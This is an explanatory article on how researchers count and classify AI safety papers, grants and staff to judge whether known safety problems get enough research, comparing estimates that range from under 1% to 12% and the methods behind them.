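# Measuring whether known AI safety problems are receiving adequate research effort

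## What it means for a known problem to get enough research

AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Researchers, companies, funders and governments have drawn up many lists of the field's open problems. A listed problem may still have nobody working on it, so several groups have tried to find out how much work each one gets. They count papers, trace grants, estimate headcounts, read papers closely and ask experts. The results are useful mainly to people deciding where additional researchers or grants should go. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, warn that funders who ignore what AI companies are likely to study may waste money duplicating that work.

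*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a recent example of such a list. It came out in July 2026, after a two-day meeting in Singapore that May. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and from the government AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. The document covers technical research on general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) but not policy research.

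The paper sorts about twenty topics into four groups. Risk assessment is the study of how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers methods for making a system safer before its release, and control covers ways of monitoring it and intervening afterwards. Societal resilience covers preparing the rest of society for failures and misuse. It became a separate group in 2026 because incidents kept growing despite efforts at prevention. For most topics, the paper describes recent changes, what existing methods can do and where they fall short.

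The organisers wanted to agree on priorities and to "surface areas that require more investment". They got wide agreement on which topics belong on the list, but according to the conclusion, contributors differ on how to prioritise them. An entry therefore records a problem that a broad group of experts acknowledges and thinks deserves work. The writers only occasionally comment on how many people work on a problem. For example, Casper and Mindermann (2026) call the study of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research" and cite two papers from 2023. They may well be right, but this is a judgement, and checking it would require some kind of count.

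### The research areas

Anyone who counts has to divide the field up first. Different studies draw the lines differently, but nine names come back again and again when they report shares of papers or money:

- Interpretability is research on reading what a model computes from its internal workings.
- Alignment training is the use of further training to make a model behave as its developers intend, often by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer.
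- Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find inputs that make it behave harmfully.
- Adversarial robustness is the defender's side of the same contest: building systems that keep behaving well under attack.
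- Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of whether a model could, say, help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
- Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, so that they can study the fault and try out remedies, much as biologists use fruit flies.
- Multi-agent safety is research on risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another.
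- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions.

Known problems are loosely defined. Scalable oversight, for example, has at least two standard definitions, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives side by side. Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016 as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Sam Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. A paper on making human labelling cheaper fits the first definition but arguably not the second. Delaney and colleagues have no separate category for scalable oversight. They discuss it under "enhancing human feedback", which also includes ordinary training on human preferences, so their results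 give no separate share for scalable oversight.

### From naming a problem to solving it

Several things have to happen between a problem's first appearance on a list and its solution, and each leaves a different trace.

| Link | What has happened | Where the trace is |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Experts have put the problem in an agenda, a report or the introduction of a paper | The documents themselves |
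| Funded | A funder or company has set money aside for it | Grant records and, where they exist, company budgets |
| Staffed | People spend working time on it and have the computing power they need | Headcounts and estimates of computing power |
| Published on | Papers about it have appeared | Counts of preprints and conference papers |
| Advanced | Some part of what a solution must settle is closer to being settled | Close reading of the papers, and experts' opinions |

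A grant is money that a funder gives for a described piece of work and does not expect back. Headcounts are usually in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time, or any mix of workers that adds up to the same time, such as two people working half time. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before other researchers have reviewed it. Most machine-learning preprints go on a server called arXiv. Machine-learning researchers publish more at conferences than in journals, and reviewers at these conferences accept or reject full papers. The three largest general machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

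The links need not come in that order. A company can assign ten people to a problem without a grant and publish nothing, and a professor on a university salary can write a paper that no funder asked for. One missing link is therefore poor evidence that the others are missing.

An invented case shows how a problem can do well on one measure of research effort and badly on another. Suppose researchers suspect that safety training wears off when an AI system runs unattended for months. The problem appears in fifteen research agendas and two government reports. A foundation includes it among the topics of a $10 million programme, but few people apply, and only $300,000 goes to it. The money pays two researchers for a year. Because hour-long tests cost little to run, the two run a great many of them and write six papers, none of which follows a system for longer than a day. Somebody who counted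 only the agendas, or only the papers, would think the problem was getting enough research, even though it received little money and the papers made little progress on it.

A funder may list a problem but be reluctant to fund work on it. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large American philanthropy since renamed Coefficient Giving, described 21 research areas in a call for proposals on technical AI safety. It starred the areas it was especially eager to fund. It marked others with a dagger, set a high bar for funding them, and advised applicants to avoid them if they had a choice. A proposal's chances therefore depended a good deal on how its area was marked.

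The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, includes a problem that nobody seems to be working on. The reviewers matched 13 problems from a list that the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple published in 2023 with current research agendas. The review's *Methodology* defines an agenda as a line of work with similar methods or aims, or simply a shared circle of people, and an agenda usually spans several papers and organisations. The problem with the most agendas, 29, was that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations. Another 26 agendas were matched with the worry that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. No agenda was matched with the problem that a plan good enough to solve alignment may be too complicated for people to check.

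That zero is uncertain because the reviewers matched agendas to problems using their best guess about which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. Some of the 26 agendas on fooled supervisors probably bear on uncheckable plans too, since both problems involve people judging work they cannot follow. The number of agendas also doesn't track the number of people working on them, because, as the reviewers stress, agendas range from tightly organised projects to enormous, leaderless ones. Still, problems on the same list have anywhere from 0 to 29 agendas, so a problem's presence on the list is a poor indicator of how much activity there is around it.

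The chain stops at "advanced", but a solved problem can still cause harm if nobody applies the solution, and measures of research effort cannot detect that failure. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress on scalable oversight in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. The Singapore Consensus says more broadly that some prominent incidents of the past year were of kinds that researchers had predicted and had known for years how to mitigate.

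### How much, how deep, and whether it is enough

People who ask whether a problem gets enough research often conflate three questions: how much money, researcher time and computing power it gets, how deep the research goes, and whether the effort is sufficient. The answers can differ for the same problem, and each question requires different evidence.

Effort is the easiest to measure, but we can infer little about any one problem from a total for the whole field. Safety papers are a small share of all AI papers, but even in a small field, researchers can concentrate on a few favourite topics and leave others unstudied.

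Depth is how far research addresses the part of a problem that a solution would have to settle, as opposed to naming the problem or studying an easier version of it. Scalable oversight, for example, has its own literature, including experiments on debate and on weaker systems supervising stronger ones. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known work on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that AI systems now produce when they do research. If, as the paper contends, that is the part that matters most, a large number of papers on scalable oversight would be only mildly reassuring. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the overseeing would judge the same literature more favourably. Judgements of depth depend on what one thinks a solution would look like, and people in this field disagree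 about that.

Whether a problem gets enough research depends on the standard used, and most statements on the subject don't give one. The Singapore Consensus says that the present state of the science "does not adequately cover some severe risks", but gives no figure. Adequate could mean enough research to bring a risk below some level by some date, a fair share compared with other problems, or as much work as researchers can usefully do. The same problem can get enough research by one of these standards and too little by another.

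Adversarial robustness shows how hard it is to judge whether a problem is getting enough research. The Singapore Consensus reports that developers' work on safeguards has greatly raised the effort an attacker needs. It also reports that one large competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems already in use, and that the best attack methods still beat the best models. The work has helped, but the problem remains unsolved. Readers could conclude that it needs more people or that it needs different ideas, and the number of papers published is consistent with either conclusion.

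Conversely, a modest research effort can already be close to enough. Casper and Mindermann describe the science on AI-made sexual abuse imagery as "comparatively mature". They think the bigger challenges are common standards, adoption by companies, and safeguards that users cannot remove. Only the last of these is mainly a research problem. A funder who saw few new papers on detecting such images and paid for more might be funding the wrong work.

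When funders and researchers compare problems, they usually use three terms from effective altruism, a movement concerned with where money and time do the most good. Importance is how much harm a solution would prevent. Tractability is how much progress an added unit of effort would bring. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem gets now, usually judged relative to its importance, so a minor problem with two researchers may be less neglected than a grave one with fifty. Counts of papers, grants and people are direct evidence of neglectedness but much weaker evidence of tractability. Delaney and colleagues explicitly exclude how promising each approach is from their study, and they give this as one reason not to use the study alone to decide what to fund.

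Neglect and low tractability are also hard to tell apart from outside, because researchers tend to avoid problems they don't know how to start on. The Shallow Review acknowledges in its *Methodology* that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that can already yield a paper. Other problems will look neglected in any such survey, though a few people might be quietly making progress on them, or more money might achieve very little until someone has a better idea. Delaney and colleagues argue that this should not deter funders. Because nobody can predict research success well, they think funders should often back long shots that would matter a great deal if they worked, and they see particular value in work on risks that other approaches don't address.

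## How safety papers are identified, sorted and counted

Published papers are the easiest evidence of research to collect, so most attempts to measure safety research start with them. Researchers first choose a pool of papers, such as all those accepted by certain conferences in a given period. They then use a classifier, which is a rule or a language model that assigns each paper to a category. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, points out that no authoritative journal or database label identifies AI safety papers. Each group has therefore defined the field itself, and their estimates of safety's share of AI papers range from less than 1% to about 12%.

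### Searching for words

Keyword search is the simplest method. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote thirteen search queries, roughly one for each topic. They tried each query in Scopus, a commercial index of journals and conference papers, checked a sample of the results, and reworded the query until about 90% of the results were on topic. Then they ran the queries in two other databases, Web of Science and Google Scholar. The search covered papers from 1985 to 2019.

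The query for adversarial robustness was just the phrase "adversarial examples". For interpretability, a paper had to contain "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability". Juric and colleagues found strong growth since 2015, with interpretability contributing the most. They found far less work on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

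The 90% figure measures how many of the results were relevant. It doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. An interpretability paper that refers only to "neural networks", for example, would not match. Topics without their own vocabulary were the hardest to search for, and Juric and colleagues dropped verifiability because they could not find a query with few enough irrelevant results. Other queries seem to have been very broad. Decision trees (1,017 papers) and fuzzy systems (929) were among the most common subject keywords in the results, though both techniques are decades old and few people now associate them with AI safety. The word "interpretable" probably brought in many of these papers.

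Keyword searches can miss many relevant papers. *Identifying AI Research* (2023) tested one such search. It was written by Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the think tank to which ETO belongs. They applied 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, which CSET analysts had compiled to find AI papers, to 88,305 papers from leading AI conferences. Nearly all of these should count as AI papers, but the search found only half, which means its recall (the share of relevant papers it finds) was 50%. Safety is a vaguer subject than AI, so a list of safety terms could easily do worse.

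### Following citations

Papers on the same problem tend to cite each other, whatever words they use. CSET's Map of Science makes use of this by grouping papers into clusters according to their citations. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched the map for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving it as a fixed formula. They worked in four steps:

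1. They took keywords from three overviews of the field, leaving out phrases such as "distributional shift" that the rest of machine learning uses too.
2. They listed every cluster in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about a safety topic.
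4. They read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers looked relevant. That left eight.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, while clusters on AI of any kind held more than 1.9 million, so Toner and Acharya estimated that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. They also estimated the share of relevant papers in each cluster, which ranged from 62% to 96%. Counting only the relevant papers gives a total of about 12,700, or 0.7%. But this total leaves out relevant papers in clusters that failed the test, and Toner and Acharya thought there were probably many of those.

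Toner and Acharya's definition of robustness covered much more than language models, which were not yet the centre of the field. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a system fail, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign. They wondered whether the topic's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems.

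The method depends on how citations group papers into clusters. One discarded cluster, on language processing, included some work on how language models represent language. A current count would treat much work of that kind as interpretability, but Toner and Acharya judged only about 16% of the cluster relevant and were unsure where to draw the line. Clusters also suit large, settled topics better than small ones. According to Schoeberl and colleagues, the Map of Science includes only clusters of at least 50 publications, so a topic with 30 papers is included in a larger cluster instead of having its own.

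### Training a classifier on labelled papers

ETO publishes the best-known estimate, that about 2% of AI research is about safety. ETO also runs the Map of Science, but this figure comes from a classifier that its staff trained on examples. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rough rules for guessing whether a paper is safety research, most of them matches on words, venues or dates, and used them to label a larger set of papers automatically. Finally, they trained a statistical model on those labels and ran it over ETO's database of scholarly articles.

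A classifier can combine many weak clues, but it still learns from a definition someone chose, and ETO's is broad. It covers research meant to make AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. That includes work on explainability, unwanted bias, noisy input data and coordination between people and machines, but not research agendas or most work on privacy. Even with a shared written definition, two trained readers disagreed on a quarter of the papers they both checked.

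ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used a classifier to count about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with output growing 315% over the period. The news site Semafor, which first reported the finding in April 2024, added that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still around 2% of AI research.

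The 2% figure is a six-year average rounded to the nearest percent, so it doesn't show that safety's share rose. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that total AI output more than doubled from 2017 to 2022. Safety output more than quadrupled over the same period, so its share in 2022 must have been well above its share in 2017, perhaps nearly double.

ETO's data also change between releases. The 2018–2023 figures imply at least 13,000 safety articles with American authors, but the table on ETO's current website lists 11,829 for 2019–2024. The same table shows American output growing over that period, so moving the window forward a year should have raised the number. The database has probably changed.

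Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) gave a much more prominent estimate in *Science*, writing in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. They did not count papers themselves but cited two earlier works. These were probably the CSET cluster study and ETO's data, since their results of "less than 1 percent" and 2% fit the range, and Ashwin Acharya is an author of both the CSET study and the *Science* paper. If so, the range combines two definitions of safety and two methods, and its data ends in 2022, before most of the field's recent growth.

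*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gave a similar figure, which put safety papers at about 2% of papers at top machine-learning venues. The two figures don't confirm each other, because the first covers the whole scholarly literature on AI, including applied work in other sciences, and the second covers a few selective conferences.

### Having a language model read the abstracts

Older classifiers have trouble with words that mean different things in different papers. "Alignment", for example, can refer to human values or to lining up two medical images. A language model can usually distinguish these meanings using the rest of the abstract, and running one on tens of thousands of abstracts is now cheap.

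A tracker that appeared in 2026 covers all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its makers used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, meaning work on misaligned or highly capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and everything else. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

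| Year | Safety's share | Classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold in seven years, with a sharp jump between 2023 and 2024. The three conferences have had similar shares, so the absence of NeurIPS from the 2026 figure probably makes little difference. The 2019 figure is less certain because it is based on only nine safety papers. If three of them were wrongly counted as safety papers, the increase would be nearly 40-fold.

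The tracker's makers also searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of dedicated safety groups, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to one of these organisations. They included five of the nine papers from 2019 and 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the makers could retrieve.

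These organisations publish more every year, so most of the growth must come from elsewhere. Mainstream researchers may be taking up safety problems in large numbers. Some may also be using the language of safety to describe work they would have done anyway, and affiliations alone don't distinguish the two. The list's makers estimate that they overlooked about 10% of affiliations, and a new safety group that isn't on the list is counted as an outsider.

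Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did a similar count to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Their pool was 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the tracker's three, four more on AI and language processing, and three on ethics and society. Their definition of safety was close to the tracker's and focused on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems.

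Silva and Oduro first had a DeepSeek model sort every abstract, with instructions to keep any paper it was unsure about. It kept 3,172 as possible safety papers. A second DeepSeek model then read those more closely and judged whether safety was the main goal, an equal goal or a side note. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where safety was a side note, which left 2,182 and lowered safety's share of the pool from 4.6% to 3.1%.

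To check the labels, the researchers had one of Google's Gemma models repeat both stages on samples of the papers. It and the original model agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage. In the second, which judged whether safety was more than a side note, they agreed on 85%, but most papers passed that test, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the researchers then read the 34 papers on which the models differed in the second stage and sided with the original label in 29 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, so a mistake that both made would have gone unnoticed.

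Silva and Oduro put the share of safety papers at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, very close to the tracker's figures. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. The agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it looks because both used DeepSeek models, sorted papers into almost the same four classes, and drew on overlapping pools whose research areas were also similar: Silva and Oduro's 19 include all 17 of the tracker's. The two counts are closer to one measurement repeated than to two independent measurements, but they do show that small changes in the instructions don't alter the overall trend.

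| Research area | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Share | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | 761 | 34.9% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | 127 | 5.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | 422 | 19.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | 113 | 5.2% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | 11 | 0.5% |
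| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% | 18 | 0.8% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | 37 | 1.7% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% | 21 | 1.0% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% | 6 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | under 0.1% |
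| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such area | | 91 | 4.2% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | no such area | | 13 | 0.6% |

Safeguards are protections around a model, such as filters. Control means getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers and 60% of the tracker's. Part of that gap arises because the two projects drew the line differently between attacking a system (red-teaming) and defending it (adversarial robustness). Together, those two categories make up 25% of the papers in each count.

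Interpretability's first place is also partly due to Silva and Oduro's instructions, which counted any research that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models that nobody would deploy. Many people do that research to prevent serious harm, and others do it out of curiosity about how networks work. If half of the 761 interpretability papers had been put in another class, the area's share would have fallen from 35% to 21%, below red-teaming's.

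Silva and Oduro also found that more than half of safety papers in 2020 aimed to understand models, while about 60% in 2025 dealt with attacking, defending, constraining or evaluating them. They write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over that period, so the number on agent foundations went from about six to about eight. That is a decline only if the problem needs a fixed share of the field's attention rather than a fixed amount of work.

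Some problems that feature heavily in public warnings are the subject of very few papers. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk together account for 28 of Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers. The tracker lists 101 papers in the same four areas, or 4% of its total.

Silva and Oduro then recorded what kinds of evidence the papers rely on, judging from their abstracts. A paper can use more than one kind.

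| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inner workings of models | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on systems | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Fewer than twenty safety papers in six years of conferences drew on systems in real use. The true number may be somewhat higher because abstracts omit details, but such omissions do not easily explain the difference from ethics papers, which Silva and Oduro coded in the same way. This shortage matters most for problems that appear only after release, such as a system's slow effects on its users. Those problems could have many papers about them but almost no direct observations.

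Silva and Oduro found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly a result of their sorting rules, which normally put work on social bias in the ethics class. So they also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their class, and found that only three describe racial harm as a safety issue.

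### Why the shares run from under 1% to 12%

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for safety keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main conferences on language processing. More than 2,000 of the roughly 18,000 papers from 2025 matched, or about 12%. That is roughly twice the tracker's share for the same year.

Chalkidis and Søgaard counted a broader set of topics as safety, including toxic language, unfair treatment of groups, sexual and violent content, misinformation, and whether a model gets its facts right. The largest areas they found were discrimination and hate speech, and "information hazards", which are mostly about false statements. In the tracker, most of that work would fall under ethics or reliability. Even with this broader scope, they found only 10 papers from 2025 on effects on users' thinking or mental health. They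 found no papers on deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop using because a machine does the work.

The choice of definition also changes how fast the field seems to be growing. By Chalkidis and Søgaard's count, safety rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. The tracker's share rose about sixfold over the same years, from 1.0% to 6.1%. Most of the broader topics were already well established in 2022, which fits Silva and Oduro's finding that ethics held steady at 5% to 7% of papers throughout. Research on misaligned and highly capable systems, however, started from almost nothing.

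| Count | Papers searched | What counts as safety | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI research worldwide | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Citation clusters | Under 1% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | Broad, with bias and explainability | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| Conference tracker | Three conferences, 2025 | Misaligned and highly capable systems | Language model | 6.1% |
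| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2025 | Much the same | Language model | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Machine-learning and language conferences, 2025 | Broad, with fairness, toxicity and factual accuracy | Keywords | About 12% |

Different definitions of safety research can't explain all the variation in its estimated share, because ETO uses one of the broadest definitions and reports one of the lowest shares. ETO divides by all AI research, which includes many applied papers in medicine, engineering and other fields whose authors have little reason to write about safety. The choice of years also matters, because ETO's data end just before the sharp rise that both conference counts show after 2023.

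The total number of AI papers, the denominator in calculating safety's share of AI research, is uncertain. Schoeberl and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI papers in a database of 72 million publications. Each method returned between 1.7 million and 2.7 million papers. Five million papers appeared on at least one list, but only about 595,000 appeared on all four. Dividing the same number of safety papers by the smallest list instead of the largest would raise the share by more than half. Using a pool of conference papers avoids this problem because anyone can look up how many papers a conference accepted.

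Even two similar totals can come from largely different sets of papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for those containing at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 3,483 contained safety terms, with or without ethics terms. That is 3.4% of all the papers searched, close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1% for the same years.

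Silva and Oduro matched the papers that appear in both datasets and compared their labels. The two projects agreed on most ethics papers. But of 1,882 papers labelled as safety in Roytburg and Miller's data, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27% as safety, with 31% going to reliability and 32% to general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller follow an older usage in which safety includes the robustness of any AI system, and some of the other papers use safety vocabulary in a different sense, for instance in work on cautious learning methods. The two projects' totals therefore don't confirm each other.

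### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

Even after the definition and the pool are fixed, a count contains errors because the classifier misses some safety papers and mislabels some other papers as safety. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-safety papers it mislabels. If we know this rate and the classifier's recall, we can estimate the true share of safety papers from the observed share.

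Call the true share *T*, the recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*. The observed share *O* consists of the safety papers that the classifier finds plus the other papers that it mislabels:

O = R × T + F × (1 − T)

Solving for the true share gives:

T = (O − F) / (R − F)

Suppose the classifier's recall is 85% and its false-positive rate is 2%. These figures are assumed for illustration; the tracker's makers have not published such figures. An observed share of 8.3% then becomes 7.6% (6.3 divided by 83), which is a small correction. An observed share of 3% becomes 1.2% (1 divided by 83), less than half the observed share.

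If 120 of 10,000 papers are about safety, a classifier that finds 102 of them and mislabels 2% of the other 9,880 as safety will label 300 papers as safety. Of those 300, 198, or about two thirds, are not about safety. If the same classifier labels 8.3% of the 10,000 papers as safety, about 185 of those 830 are mislabeled and about 645 are correct.

Corrected estimates of small shares are also very sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the false-positive rate is 1% instead of 2%, a measured share of 3% is corrected to 2.4% instead of 1.2%. A measured share of 8.3% is corrected to 8.7%, so the classifier now understates the true share. Recall matters much less for the small share. If the false-positive rate stays at 2%, lowering recall from 85% to 70% raises the corrected estimate from 1.2% to 1.5%.

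The tracker's false-positive rate must have been below 2% in its early years. A classifier that mislabels 2% of ordinary papers would report a safety share of at least 2% even if there were no safety papers. The tracker reported 0.3% for 2019, so its false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.3%. If the rate were the same in 2026, the true share would be around 9.4%, assuming the same 85% recall. But the rate may be higher now, because far more papers are about language models, and a paper on making a chatbot follow instructions can look a lot like one on making it safe.

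ETO measured its classifier's errors on a test set of papers that its staff had labelled. The classifier found 79.8% of the safety papers (its recall), and 73.1% of the papers it labelled as safety were safety papers (its precision). If those rates applied everywhere, the corrected count for 2018–2023 would be about 41,000 articles instead of 45,000. But error rates are only reliable for a pool with a similar mix of papers, and ETO's staff had gathered the test papers partly from safety-related conferences and workshops. The published scores imply that about three in ten of them were safety papers and that the classifier mislabelled about 13% of the rest. If it had mislabelled other AI papers at that rate, false positives alone would have pushed safety's share of all AI research above 10%, and ETO found 2%. The classifier must do much better on ordinary AI papers, most of which are easy to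 rule out.

Classification errors distort the counts for particular problems most, because each problem accounts for a tiny fraction of the papers. The tracker found 27 papers on agent foundations among 55,794. If its model had wrongly given that label to one ordinary paper in every 2,000, it would have mislabeled about 28 papers. Papers can also be assigned to the wrong area within safety. If 1% of the interpretability papers belonged under model organisms, the count for model organisms would rise from 5 to about 12.

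The comparison with Silva and Oduro suggests that errors of this size are realistic. The two counts differ by a factor of 1.2 or less for alignment training and interpretability, but by a factor of five for dangerous-capability evaluations and more than four for control. Differences in scope and categories explain some of this, since the tracker includes 2026, and Silva and Oduro had a separate area for evaluations of harm that may have absorbed some of the papers. Still, counts that vary this much between two similar methods cannot show whether work on dangerous-capability evaluations has doubled.

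Spot checks can't reliably show whether a classifier has missed papers on a small topic. If it had missed ten papers on control out of more than 50,000, a random sample of 1,000 rejected papers would most likely contain none of them. For a small topic, it is better to start with a loose search, as Silva and Oduro did in their first stage, and then have people read all the results. One person could read a few hundred abstracts in a few days, and the funder would then have a list of actual papers on the problem instead of an estimated percentage.

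## What AI companies publish and what they keep back

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also do safety research, and they decide how much of it to publish. Counting their papers can underestimate this research, because the search may miss some papers and the company may not have published all of its work. A better search can find the missed papers but not the unpublished work, so researchers have tried to infer what is unpublished from what a company stands to gain.

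In a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Delaney and colleagues counted papers on "safe AI development" from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They use the term to mean technical work that makes a new system unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They therefore left out work on repairing systems already in use, protecting models against theft, and making the rest of society more resilient. Later researchers have reused their count.

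The researchers searched the three companies' websites by hand and wrote a program to find arXiv papers that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. After discarding irrelevant results, they had 80 papers. They read every title and abstract and put each paper in the one category that fitted best, using a language model to check their choices. They had drawn up the eleven categories beforehand from research agendas and conversations with experts, so a category could turn out to be empty.

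| Category | Papers | Share | What Delaney and colleagues expected from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Continued strong interest |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Continued interest |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Continued interest |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Continued interest |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | More work, especially if systems start to seek power |
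| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | More work if early results are promising |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Little change |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Little change |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Possibly little change |
| Control | 0 | 0% | More work if outsiders show that it is promising |

Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to design a biological weapon. Safety by design, which includes agent foundations, means looking for alternatives to deep learning that would make a system's safety easier to prove or check. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all current AI.

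The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. The percentages at the bottom of the table mean little, since the 1% for model organisms is a single paper.

### Papers the search missed

The first version of the study reported only 61 papers because a fault in the code had excluded some of the arXiv results. Delaney and colleagues finished a corrected version in September 2024, in which the total rose by almost a third and the number of empty categories fell from three to two. They still expected companies to neglect the same three categories. They also still credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although they now count 19, so the 17 is probably left over from the first version.

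Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study. He wrote that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output from the period. He also thought that two other papers had the wrong label, but he had looked at a language model's provisional labels, which the researchers had since reviewed and changed.

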